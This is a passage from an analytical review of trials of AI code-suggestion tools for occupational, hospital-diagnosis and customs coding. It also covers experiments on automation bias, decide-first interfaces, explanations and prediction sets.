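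However, the share of summaries that coders handled with AI rose from 37% in October to 80% in November and 91% in December. If they handled equal numbers of summaries each month, about 68% of the manual coding took place in October, compared with 18% of the AI-assisted coding. Anything else that made coding faster later in the year, such as a lighter caseload or more practice, would then look like an effect of AI. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that changes over time may have affected the result, and their main analysis did not adjust for the week. A national change of ICD-10 version also cut the rotation short.

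The ranking of the models is another reason for caution. Dai and colleagues compared the models' output with the codes that coders assigned during the trial:

| Model | Share of the assigned codes that the model found | Share of the model's codes that the coders assigned |
|---|---|---|
| HAN | 17% | 34% |
| PubMedGPT-2 | 42% | 70% |
| BioMistral | 73% | 78% |

Coding with HAN was faster than coding by hand, even though a coder would have had to find most of the codes without help and reject most of the suggestions. PubMedGPT-2 also saved more time than BioMistral, although it found far fewer codes. If good suggestions were the main reason for the saving, BioMistral should have saved the most time. The rise in AI use over time could explain part of this pattern. Coders may also have searched less thoroughly once some codes were on the screen, but the timings don't show whether they did.

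In the New Taipei trial, the median time per case was 5 minutes 39 seconds without suggestions and 5 minutes 43 seconds with them. Five of the eight coders were faster with the tool and three were slower. Chen and colleagues suggest that the coders were not yet used to the system and that the cases were fairly simple, since the same coders estimated 20 to 40 minutes per case in their daily work. They nevertheless conclude that the system shortened coding from 20 to 40 minutes to 30 seconds per case, but the 30 seconds is only the time the software takes to produce its predictions.

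### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Langezaal and colleagues also measured inter-coder reliability. The four pairs of coders who had worked on the same descriptions can be compared with each other, and all five coders can be compared with the reference codes, which earlier coders had assigned for CONSTANCES. These are the average kappas for the most detailed codes:

| Agreement | By hand | With OPERAS | Rise |
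|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation codes, between coders | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Occupation codes, coder and reference | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Industry codes, between coders | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Industry codes, coder and reference | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.05 |

For occupations, agreement between coders rose almost twice as much as agreement with the reference, but for industries, agreement with the reference rose more. (These rises are calculated from the unrounded averages.)

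Two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to choose the same code, even if the suggestion is wrong. Take the survey respondent who "keeps the accounts for a small firm", and suppose that the reference code is bookkeeper (3433). Without software, each coder has a 50% chance of choosing 3433 and a 50% chance of choosing accounting clerk (4121), so two coders agree half the time. If the software puts 4121 first and each coder has an 80% chance of accepting it, both choose 4121 in 64% of cases and both choose 3433 in another 4%. Agreement rises from 50% to 68%, while accuracy falls from 50% to 20%.

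More generally, if each coder independently picks one of the two codes with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Agreement between the coders is lowest at $p = 0.5$ and rises as $p$ moves in either direction. A suggestion that pushes both coders toward the wrong code therefore raises agreement as much as one that pushes them equally hard toward the right code.

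The French results give some evidence that coders sometimes agreed on a code that differed from the reference. Coders P2 and P5 agreed with each other on occupations at a kappa of 0.70 when they used OPERAS, while P2 agreed with the reference at only 0.61. They can't both have matched the reference more often than P2 did, so if kappa is close to plain percentage agreement here, they must have entered the same non-reference code for at least about 9% of the descriptions. When they worked by hand, this minimum was zero, because their agreement with each other (0.59) was no higher than P2's agreement with the reference (0.60). For the other three pairs, the minimum was between 0% and 6% with OPERAS and between 0% and 4% by hand.

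Some of these shared codes may be better than the reference codes. Consistency is also useful because a mistake that everyone makes is easier to find and correct later. But shared errors don't cancel out in a large dataset the way scattered errors partly do. If all coders record bookkeepers as clerks, a labour survey will undercount bookkeepers however many people it interviews. Langezaal and colleagues expected agreement to rise for the reason given here, and they recommend such tools only if someone has validated the suggestions.

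### Accuracy against a reference code

All five French coders agreed more with the reference when they used OPERAS, for both occupations and industries. This is encouraging, but the reference may favour the tool. The trial used the models from the 2023 OPERAS paper, and the trial paper cites that earlier paper for statistics on the CONSTANCES descriptions and their effect on the models' performance. This suggests that the team trained the models on codes from the same cohort. If so, a coder who accepts a suggestion moves closer to what the cohort's earlier coders would have chosen, whether or not they were right. The trial paper does not state whether the team kept the 652 trial descriptions out of the training data.

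In the earlier tests, the model's first suggestion matched the reference for 68.8% of occupation codes and 78.9% of industry codes. In the trial, coders using OPERAS agreed with the reference at only about 0.63 for occupation and 0.51 for industry. Taken at face value, these figures mean the coders would have scored higher by accepting every first suggestion, but the trial descriptions may have been harder than the earlier test cases. Some also lacked detail, so the reference gave only a broad industry code for them. If the model had learned the earlier coders' habits, coders in the trial could also have scored lower for correcting a suggestion with good reason.

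With Easy-ICD, accuracy rose from 62% to 67% on long notes and from 60% to 70% on short ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Combining the two types of note makes the comparison fairer, because every participant coded ten notes by hand and ten with the tool. Participants were right on 92 of 150 notes (61%) by hand and 103 of 150 (69%) with the tool. Even if all the notes were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 18.

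The reference codes came mainly from one senior Swedish coder, who could discuss difficult cases with a Norwegian colleague. The protocol, however, describes two coders who reviewed the notes independently and then resolved their differences. With only 20 notes, each one accounts for 5% of the result, so a few debatable reference codes could noticeably change both accuracy figures.

Easy-ICD scored 0.88 for its top five suggestions in its developers' tests, while trial participants using it reached 69% accuracy. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 0.88 is an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of suggested codes that are right) and recall (the share of right codes that the system suggests). If the right code was on the list for about 88% of the trial notes, then by the accuracy formula given earlier, participants chose it in at most 0.69/0.88, or 78%, of those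 notes. They would have passed over a correct code on the screen at least a fifth of the time. Coverage of the 20 trial notes may have been lower than 88%, in which case more of the errors would have occurred because the right code was missing from the list.

The clearest improvement is in the New Taipei trial, where the coders' median F1 score rose from 0.832 to 0.922. Six coders improved and two got slightly worse. The model's own F1 score for diagnoses was only 0.715, on records from the hospital that supplied its training data, so it was less accurate than most of the coders it helped. It could still help them because a hospital record often needs several codes, and a coder can find a forgotten diagnosis on a list that misses others the coder already has. Occupational coders, who usually assign one code per job, have less to gain in this way.

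The trial's design makes the size of the improvement uncertain. Everyone coded one set of cases without the tool, then a different set of only five cases with it. The most experienced coder set the reference codes. The two coders with the lowest initial scores improved most, by more than 0.2 each, while the coder with the highest score got worse. If the low scores came partly from difficult cases, those coders would probably have improved on a new set of cases even without the tool.

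Chen and colleagues report the improvement as significant at the 5% level, but the exact version of their test gives a p-value of about 0.055 when applied to the eight published pairs of scores. They may have used the usual large-sample approximation, which gives a value just under 0.05. The difference has little practical meaning, though it shows how much the finding depends on eight people.

Dai and colleagues state that the AI-assisted workflows in Kaohsiung maintained coding accuracy, but the main text of their article gives no figure for the coders' accuracy with or without AI. It reports only the models' accuracy, measured against the codes that the coders themselves assigned, mostly while using AI. If a coder accepted a wrong suggestion, that suggestion counted as correct. The figures therefore can't show whether the coders' accuracy rose, fell or stayed the same. To find out, the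 hospital would need independent experts to recode a sample of manual and AI-assisted records without knowing which were which.

The Kaohsiung coders may also have been correcting a draft rather than choosing from a shortlist. The language models generate a set of codes for the whole record, with the main diagnosis separate from the rest, rather than several alternatives for one diagnosis. Deleting a wrong code is fairly easy, but noticing a missing one requires the coder to read the record.

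### The Korean customs model

The customs evidence is mostly about the software. Lee and colleagues tested their model for the Korea Customs Service on 5,000 recent requests for a classification ruling. Across 925 difficult six-digit codes, the right code was among the first three suggestions 93.9% of the time. Zhang and colleagues note that the model retrieves earlier rulings as explanations. In a user study with 32 customs experts, Lee and colleagues conclude that the suggestions and explanations can substantially reduce the time and effort of a review. Neither result shows how accurate the officers' final codes were.

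Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Classification of Goods Using Text Descriptions With Sentences Retrieval*, describe an earlier version that covered only electrical goods. The software first predicted the four-digit heading from the description. It then retrieved up to seven sentences matching the description from the official manual and used them to help predict the six-digit code. The officer saw three candidate codes, each with similar past cases.

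The software looked for these past cases only among goods that already had the suggested code, so each candidate came with precedents in its favour. An officer could compare the precedents for the three candidates, which helps if the right code is among them. If it isn't, the officer sees three wrong candidates with supporting cases and no precedents for the right code.

Using the retrieved sentences raised the share of correct first suggestions from 89.1% to 89.6% but lowered top-three accuracy from 95.5% to 93.7%. The 95.5% in the paper's abstract is for the version that made its predictions without the sentences. The sentences also varied in how well they justified a code. In the one example that the paper compares with an expert's written decision, three of the four retrieved sentences matched the expert's quotations, and the fourth was just the word "PARTS".

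About 89% of the test cases were international rather than Korean. When the team demonstrated the model at the Korea Customs Service on eleven undisclosed cases, the correct code was among its top three suggestions in nine (82%). With so few cases, this result is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 48% to 98%, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the main test.

Korean rulings on electrical goods took an average of 37.2 days, while the software produced its output in under 30 seconds. To know how much of the 37 days a tool could save, the customs service would have to measure how long officers spend searching for codes and precedents, as opposed to waiting for samples or discussing disputed cases. The field officers' comments on the IBS project page are all favourable. One officer credits the model with suggestions they might otherwise have missed, and a trial could measure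 this benefit by counting such cases.

### Whether coders caught wrong suggestions

Langezaal and colleagues argue that OPERAS's wrong suggestions did not influence the coders' final choices, noting that the coders corrected between 34% and 44% of the occupation codes and between 45% and 57% of the industry codes. These figures approximate an override rate, the share of cases in which the final code differs from the software's first suggestion. The coders did not accept every suggestion, and P5, who corrected the most, also gave OPERAS the worst rating for consistency.

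But a correction rate does not show which suggestions the coders changed. In the earlier tests, only about 21% of first suggestions for industries differed from the reference. If the same was true in the trial, coders who changed 48% on average must have replaced many suggestions that matched the reference, and they could also have accepted some wrong ones. Shortening a code because the description lacked detail may also have counted as a correction. The paper also reports the same pair of rates, 33.7% and 44.5% for the two classifications, for two coders who used OPERAS on different descriptions, which may be a copying error.

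The researchers also compared the overall distribution of codes and found no significant difference between manual coding and OPERAS. This test used broad groups, while the software suggests detailed codes. The paper describes surveyors (472B) and quantity surveyors (472C) as hard to tell apart, but a coder who always confused them would still put both in group 47, so the test would not detect the errors. Errors in opposite directions would also cancel out. Because the researchers had matched the two sets of descriptions by occupation, the distributions should have been similar even if the tool had influenced many individual choices.

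No coder saw the same description both with and without suggestions, because they would have remembered their first answer. However, the trial did collect data for a better test. Judging from the pairs that the paper reports, P1 and P4 appear to have used OPERAS on the set that the other three coders did by hand, and vice versa. For each wrong first suggestion, the researchers could count how often each group entered that code. If coders who saw the suggestion entered it 30% of the time and coders working by hand entered it 10% of the time, the 20-point difference would estimate the tool's influence.

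The Easy-ICD team could also do the planned count of adopted wrong suggestions without a new trial, because its server logged every suggestion and whether the participant accepted, modified or ignored it. In Kaohsiung, researchers would first need independent reference codes to know which suggestions were wrong. None of the trial reports describes using seeded errors, which are suggestions that researchers know are wrong and place among the real ones.

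The trials give fairly good evidence that suggestions speed up the coding of short job descriptions, and weaker evidence that they do so for hospital records. Scores against a reference rose in all three trials that measured them, so a large loss of overall accuracy seems unlikely with tools of this quality. But a single accuracy figure doesn't show how much is due to good suggestions and how much to good corrections. Suppose that coders keep every correct first suggestion and replace a share $d$ of the wrong ones with the right code. If the first suggestion is right in a share $f$ of cases, final accuracy is $f + (1-f)d$. Easy-ICD's 69% could then come from $f = 0.65$ with coders correcting about one wrong suggestion in nine ($d = 0.11$), or from $f = 0.50$ with coders correcting more than one in three ($d = 0.37$).

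Researchers who want to estimate the value of human review therefore have to assume a figure. Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated the review of AI-coded American hospital records without human coders. Their financial risk score gives more weight to errors in codes that tend to appear in expensive admissions. Checking the riskiest 20% of admissions lowered the score by 43.2% if reviewers corrected every error they encountered, and by 30.2% if they missed 30% of the errors. The simulation did not include reviewers who change a right code to a wrong one. The paper cites a source on errors in ordinary coding for its range of miss rates, 10% to 30%, but coders shown a plausible wrong code may miss errors at a different rate.

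## Experiments on following wrong advice, and on interfaces meant to prevent it

Since the 1990s, experiments in other fields have measured how often people accept wrong suggestions. The participants flew simulated aircraft or compared faces. None of them chose from a list of codes, so their error rates do not carry over directly to customs or hospital coding.

### Omission and commission errors

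*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching several gauges and a map. The session had 100 scored events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, and each type of event had its own button.

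Half of the students also had a monitoring aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid did not announce six of the events, and for six others its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the instruments were always right. Missing an unannounced event is an omission error, and following a contradicted recommendation is a commission error.

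| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 (94%) | 71.9 (82%) |
| Omission errors on 6 events | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Commission errors on 6 events | 3.92 (65%) | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid made no commission errors, and 23% followed all six wrong recommendations.

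In the NASA report's figures, students with the aid did better over the whole session, and those without it did better only on the events where the aid failed. The abstract of the 1999 article, however, states that participants without the aid outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated that result as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits.

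By the same figures, students with the aid gave about 11.2 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, or 0.13 per event, and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 where it failed, or 0.52 per event. At these rates, if students relied just as heavily on a worse aid, it would stop helping once its accuracy fell below about 80%. They would probably check a worse aid more often, so the break-even point may be lower. It should also be lower in coding, where people working unaided make far more mistakes than students watching a gauge, so suggestions have more room to help.

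Both kinds of error have equivalents in coding. An officer who accepts 3926.90 for the phone film despite the evidence on the invoice makes a commission error. A hospital coder who overlooks a diagnosis because the software's draft left it out makes an omission error. But the students could check the aid against an instrument that was never wrong, whereas an officer has to check a code against headings and notes that competent people read differently.

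### Officials and advice that fits their own view

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands on advice in public administration. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance along with evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, and the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

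That conclusion rests on a comparison between advice from an algorithm and advice from an expert. If 60% of participants had followed each against the evidence, the difference would still be zero. The experiment therefore tests whether people defer to algorithms more than to experts. An office that plans to introduce suggested codes would learn more from a comparison between wrong advice and no advice, as in the flight task.

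The second experiment replicated this result and varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance, from either the algorithm or the expert, when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this selective adherence: following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

The civil servants in the third experiment also showed no special deference to the algorithm, but the selective adherence did not replicate. The experiment took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but all the civil servants took part after the scandal, so the experiment can't separate the scandal's effect from other differences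 between officials and the earlier participants.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, tested whether officials favour advice that matches their professional judgement. They gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short scenarios, such as the robbery of a cash machine, in which a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept the suspects. From earlier interviews, the researchers knew which place officers would normally prefer. For the robbery, this was the one near the highway. The system recommended either that place or the other one, with or without an explanation, and officers rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7:

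| Recommendation | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with usual judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Matches usual judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgment, by about 0.38 points in the main analysis. The explanations had no significant effect. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and that automation bias is less of a risk in frontline work than elsewhere.

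The evidence on officers' choices is weaker than the evidence on their trust. Each extra point of trust multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 1.28, so 0.38 points would multiply them by only about 1.10. If 60% of officers would otherwise follow the advice, this would raise the figure to about 62%. A match may also influence the choice without changing the trust rating, but the analysis of choices covers only the link with trust. The scenarios had no right answer, so the experiment can't show how often officers follow wrong advice.

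The researchers had collected data for a more direct test. Some officers received no recommendation, but the published analysis leaves this group out because it did not fit the hypotheses. Comparing how often officers chose each place with and without a recommendation would show how far the advice changed their choices.

*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports a similar pattern among psychologists, who were more likely to accept an AI system's triage recommendation when it agreed with their own judgement.

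This suggests that coding officers will resist some wrong codes much better than others. An officer who reads "keeps the accounts for a small firm" as clerical work will probably question a suggestion of "crop farm labourer". The same officer will probably not question 4121, the clerk's code, even if the right code is 3433, because 4121 fits their own reading. The errors officers miss are then the ones they tend to make themselves, and software that learns from past coding decisions is likely to make many of the same errors.

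### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have proposed explanations for why people follow wrong advice, including saved effort, trust in a tool that is usually right, a sense that the tool shares the responsibility, and time pressure. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can hide the differences between these causes and lead organisations to choose training for problems that training doesn't fix.

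The idea that people follow advice to save effort only partly fits the flight experiment. Students with the aid found the task as difficult as those without it, reported as much effort, and were no better at following the target. To check a recommendation, they only had to look at another part of the same screen, although this briefly took their eyes off the joystick task. Checking a tariff code can mean reading several pages of notes, so effort may matter more in coding.

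Trust affects whether people follow advice. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, cite an earlier experiment of their own in which they told participants different accuracy rates for the same system. Participants followed it more when they believed it was more accurate. But the students in the flight task followed most of their aid's wrong recommendations even though, on average, they underestimated its accuracy. They thought its recommendations were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%.

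Students in that group who estimated that the aid had made more wrong recommendations also followed fewer of them, with a correlation of −0.44. Skitka's text describes the relation the other way round, but the negative sign in the table supports this reading. The experimenters asked for the estimates after the session, when students who had checked more would have noticed more of the aid's failures, so we can't tell from the correlation whether distrust led to checking or the reverse.

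Students who agreed that the aid allowed them to "off-load responsibility" made more commission errors. This correlation is stronger (0.66) but has the same problem, because students who had followed the aid may have been describing their behaviour accurately afterwards. In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether a second crew member would help. Pairs made about as many errors of each kind as students working alone. Having a second officer review the same suggested codes may therefore not catch more errors, although the second student, unlike a reviewer, also had arithmetic to do.

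Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the experimenters had told them. More careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so an employer can learn little from this finding about how to make people feel accountable.

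None of these studies isolates the effect of time pressure. In the flight task, every gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so all the students had the same deadline. The police officers answered a survey, and Selten and colleagues note that pressure in the field may change how officers decide. To measure it, researchers would have to give people the same advice with different deadlines. A coding office could do this fairly easily by varying daily quotas.

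Error counts also don't show whether people failed to look at the contrary evidence or looked and gave it too little weight. These problems need different remedies, because a reminder to open the notes may help an officer who skipped them but won't help one who read them and still believed the software.

### Deciding before the advice appears

One way to keep a suggestion from influencing how people see a case is to hide it until they have thought about the case themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions, in which participants had to make a first decision before seeing the AI's advice, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance (accepting wrong advice) compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

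Kokje and colleagues tested similar designs on people recruited online in Germany, who decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI system was right for 92.5% of the pairs. In one experiment, 86 participants worked under three conditions: without advice, with advice shown alongside the photographs, and with a decide-first design. In the decide-first design, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it differed from theirs. They could then change their answer.

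Participants did better with either kind of advice than without any. Their final accuracy was 93.2% with the decide-first design and 92.3% when they saw the advice at once, a difference that was not significant. The published breakdown of decisions makes it possible to calculate how often the final answer was wrong in each case:

| Pairs | Advice shown at once | Decide first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
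| AI wrong | 28% | 38% |

When the AI was wrong, participants made more errors with the decide-first design. In 26% of those cases, the participant's first answer matched the AI's wrong answer, so no advice appeared and nothing prompted them to reconsider. In another 12%, the participant was right at first and then switched to the AI's answer.

Kokje and colleagues point out that people followed wrong advice less often with the decide-first design if the cases where no advice appeared are excluded. But participants got those cases wrong by themselves, and they are excluded from only one of the two conditions. The table gives a fairer comparison for someone who wants fewer wrong final answers. It rests on only three wrong predictions per participant in each condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

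A strength of the design was that participants could, to some extent, tell good advice from bad once they had looked at the photographs themselves. They switched 59% of the time when the AI contradicted a wrong first answer, but only 16% of the time when it contradicted a right one. They had to make a second decision for about 15% of the pairs.

Showing advice only on request worked less well. In a separate experiment, 80 participants could press a key to see the AI's answer, and they did so for 27% of the pairs. Overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always visible. Participants did slightly worse when the AI was right, because they often made a mistake without asking for help. They did somewhat better when it was wrong, but the difference wasn't significant.

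People who asked for advice tended to follow it, even when it was wrong. They probably asked about the pairs they found hardest, where they had less reason to reject the answer, so this result does not show that asking makes people more trusting.

### Explanations and precedents

An explanation might help people notice bad advice if the reasons are visibly bad, but it might also make bad advice more convincing. Kokje and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations improved performance, some in which they made no difference, and some in which they increased overreliance.

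In the police experiment, the system gave a short, plausible explanation for each place it recommended. It recommended the place near the highway because robbers often flee by highway, and the other place because it would stop the suspects from reaching a neighbouring town. A similar sentence could support almost any code on a shortlist. Explanations did not significantly raise the officers' trust, but *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) reports that members of the public trusted recommendations more when they came with an explanation of any form. If trust rises whatever the explanation contains, it will also rise for wrong recommendations.

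Many coding tools explain a suggestion by showing similar past cases. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, describe earlier experiments by Kenny and colleagues with a program that recognised handwritten digits. Some participants saw three similar digits from the program's training data beside each result. They still recognised the program's errors as errors, but rated them as less wrong than did participants who saw no examples.

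Ford and Keane then compared familiar Arabic numerals with numerals from the Indian Kannada script, which their 96 English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. People took longer with the unfamiliar script and had more difficulty telling right results from wrong ones. All participants saw examples, so the experiment shows the effect of expertise but not of the examples. It still suggests that a new officer may struggle to use precedents that an experienced one would find helpful.

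If Kenny and colleagues' result applies to customs, the Korean model's one-sided precedents could make a wrong code seem more reasonable. A precedent that the customs authority decided the other way would help the officer more, because the officer could compare the facts of the two cases.

Other tools highlight the words in a record that support a diagnosis code. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (Beckh, Studeny et al., 2025) compared such highlights with passages that professional coders had marked as evidence. For roughly 80% of the codes in the test, the best model highlighted at least one of the same words. But the test covered only codes that belonged to the record, including some that the model had failed to predict, so it doesn't show what the highlights look like for a wrong suggestion. If they look just as convincing, an officer can use them to find the relevant passage but not to recognize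 that the code is wrong.

A more useful explanation might name the fact that separates two candidate codes. For the phone film, the screen could show that 3919.90 applies only if the film is self-adhesive, and that the seller's description doesn't mention whether it is. The officer would then know what to ask. This design is reasonable to test, but the experiments described here did not use it.

### Instructions, training and required reasons

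Telling people to be careful seems to have little effect. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which participants used the AI's judgements even after being told to ignore them.

Skitka's experiment with 144 students tested three kinds of training. The first group learned that they could check the aid's recommendations, and the second that they had to. The third group learned that they had to check, and also learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them.

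| Training | Commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| May check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
| Must check, with errors explained | 2.59 |

Skitka reports that the third group made significantly fewer commission errors than each of the others. The difference from the first group looks reliable, but the difference from the second is only about 1.5 standard errors if the researchers split the crews evenly. The explanation may therefore have added little to the instruction. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong recommendations, and training did not reduce omission errors.

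Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to every recommendation, and it made no difference. This is unsurprising, since a word shown next to every recommendation couldn't help students decide which ones to check. A notice such as "Please review this code before accepting" has the same weakness.

The training explained the errors in words. Practice with planted errors might work better, because people would experience missing one. But it could teach them to look only for the kinds of error used in the practice. Officers who practice spotting codes from the wrong chapter may not get better at telling a bookkeeper from an accounting clerk.

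Requiring officers to write down a reason goes further than a reminder, because they must produce something. The closest evidence is that Mosier and colleagues found no significant benefit from making pilots accountable for their performance, but this is a weak guide to the effect of written reasons for individual codes. Having to give a reason could make an officer reread the description, but the officer could also copy the software's own justification in a few seconds without checking anything. The effect may also depend on whether officers must give a reason for every code or, as in some tools in use, only for codes that differ from the first suggestion.

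### What changes with a list of codes

In the face-matching task, anyone who rejects a wrong answer is right, because only one other answer exists, whereas an officer who rejects a wrong code still has to find the right one. Suppose officers reject 60% of wrong first suggestions and then enter the right code in 70% of those cases. They correct 0.60 × 0.70, or 42%, of the wrong suggestions. If the first suggestion is right in 70% of cases and officers always keep the right ones, final accuracy is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.42, or about 83%. Counting every rejection as a correction would give 88%.

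The difficulty is greatest when the right code is missing from the list, because every candidate is then wrong. Suppose an officer considered five wrong codes one at a time and accepted each with a probability of 28%, the error rate in the face-matching task when people saw wrong advice at once. The officer would reject all five only 19% of the time (0.72⁵). Real officers compare codes with each other, and a choice between several similar codes might encourage them to think harder, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows why a modest tendency to accept a single wrong answer could become a serious problem with a longer list. (The effects of the order of the codes and of displayed probabilities come in the next section.)

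The rate of wrong suggestions also differs. The flight aid failed on 12% of events and the face-matching system on 7.5% of pairs, while OPERAS's first occupation code differed from the reference in 31% of its developers' test cases. Kokje and colleagues cite work by Carragher and Hancock in which people adjusted their reliance on a system to its actual accuracy, even when nobody had told them what it was. Officers who see more wrong codes may therefore check more, but they first have to notice the errors, which is hard without feedback when the wrong code is close to the right one.

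A decide-first design also needs a rule for what counts as disagreement. If the system alerts officers whenever their code differs from its first suggestion, they will see many alerts. The French coders changed more than a third of OPERAS's occupation codes, compared with the 15% of face pairs that needed a second decision. If the system alerts officers only when their code is missing from the list, they will see fewer alerts, but an officer who enters a wrong code that is on the list will get no warning. Neither rule catches cases where the officer and the software make the same mistake.

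Deciding first also removes much of the reason for using the software. An officer who codes every description by hand before seeing the list loses the time saved, which averaged about 21 seconds per description in the French trial, and then spends extra time on the disagreements. If officers decided first on a random tenth of descriptions, coding would take about 2 seconds longer per description on average, plus the time for second decisions. Officers could still follow wrong suggestions on the other nine tenths, but the office would regularly see what they enter without a suggestion.

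## How list length, order and displayed probabilities change the choice

The students, police officers and face-matchers in the previous experiments saw one recommendation at a time. A shortlist has a length, an order and sometimes a probability beside each code, and the software's designer decides all three. Researchers have tested length most thoroughly, usually by paying members of the public to label images. They have studied order and displayed probabilities less, and very little of the research involves official codes.

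### Lists that vary in length

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave each of 450 online participants one of three tasks. The tasks were to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choose the emotion in a Reddit comment, or decide what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Each task had ten or twenty possible labels. Participants worked without help, with the software's three most probable labels, or with a prediction set, a list that gets longer when the software is less certain. They could always choose a label outside the list, and they saw the right answer after each response.

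The researchers set the target coverage of the prediction sets to match that of the three-label lists:

| Task | Software's first label is right | Three-label list has the right label | Prediction set has the right label | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 95.0% | 94.1% | 1.68 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 2.49 |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 1.82 |

On all three tasks, participants were more accurate with prediction sets than with three-label lists, although the sets contained the right label slightly less often. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets, 55.4% with the lists and, judging from the published effect sizes, about 48% without help. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. When the team repeated the object task with weaker software, the sets lost more of their benefit than the lists did, because weaker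 software rarely narrows the choice to one label.

Response times showed no consistent pattern. Participants were clearly faster with prediction sets on the names task, but on the emotions task people without help were fastest on average, and the differences were not significant.

The emotions task most resembles occupational coding, because several labels often seem to fit. By the accuracy formula given earlier, participants picked the right emotion in at most 0.591/0.918, or 64%, of the cases in which the set contained it. Always entering the software's first label would have been more accurate, at 67.2%. Participants couldn't do this because the researchers had hidden the ranking and the probabilities, which kept the first position from influencing them but also withheld useful information.

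Participants given prediction sets for emotions chose a label from the set 92% of the time, and the sets contained the right label equally often. These matching percentages don't show whether participants knew when to trust the sets. If participants' decisions to choose a label outside the set were unrelated to whether the right label was missing, they would have rejected a faulty set in fewer than 1% of all cases.

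The software was poor at recognising bandages, batteries and a few other objects, and participants shown its sets of suggestions tended to do worse on these than participants without help. Suggestions could likewise make officers less accurate on rare codes, even if average accuracy rises.

A second experiment was less favourable to prediction sets. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) compared four conditions: no advice, one label with its probability, ten labels with their probabilities, and a prediction set. On easy images, participants did no better with prediction sets than with one or ten labels, and sometimes did worse. Prediction sets, especially short ones, had some advantage on images unlike those in the software's training data. An office would most want help with such unfamiliar cases, but a prediction set's coverage is no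 longer guaranteed for them.

In a study by Jain et al., physicians and nurses who used a Google tool that suggests possible skin conditions improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases. The study is cited in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024).

### Forbidding choices outside the list

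The evidence for the 2022 proposal to make experts choose from the list came from simulated experts. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) tested the proposal on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 choices about distorted photographs. Each photograph belonged to one of 16 categories, such as knife, bicycle or bear. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time, and the software's first label was right 84.8%.

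In the strict version of the test, participants could choose only from the prediction set, while in the lenient version they could also click "Other" and pick a different category. Participants were more accurate with the strict version at every set size that might realistically be used. They also did better with shorter sets when the set contained the right label, except on very easy images.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result with two counts from the lenient version. Participants were right less often when the set lacked the right label than they were wrong when the set contained it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) repeats this explanation as a reason to keep the restriction. But the second count is too broad, because it includes people who stayed within the set and chose the wrong label, which they could equally have done in the strict version.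 Only the extra errors caused by the freedom to leave should count. If $s_{\text{strict}}$ and $s_{\text{free}}$ are the chances of choosing the right code when the list contains it, the restriction helps when

$$c\,(s_{\text{strict}} - s_{\text{free}}) > (1-c)\,r.$$

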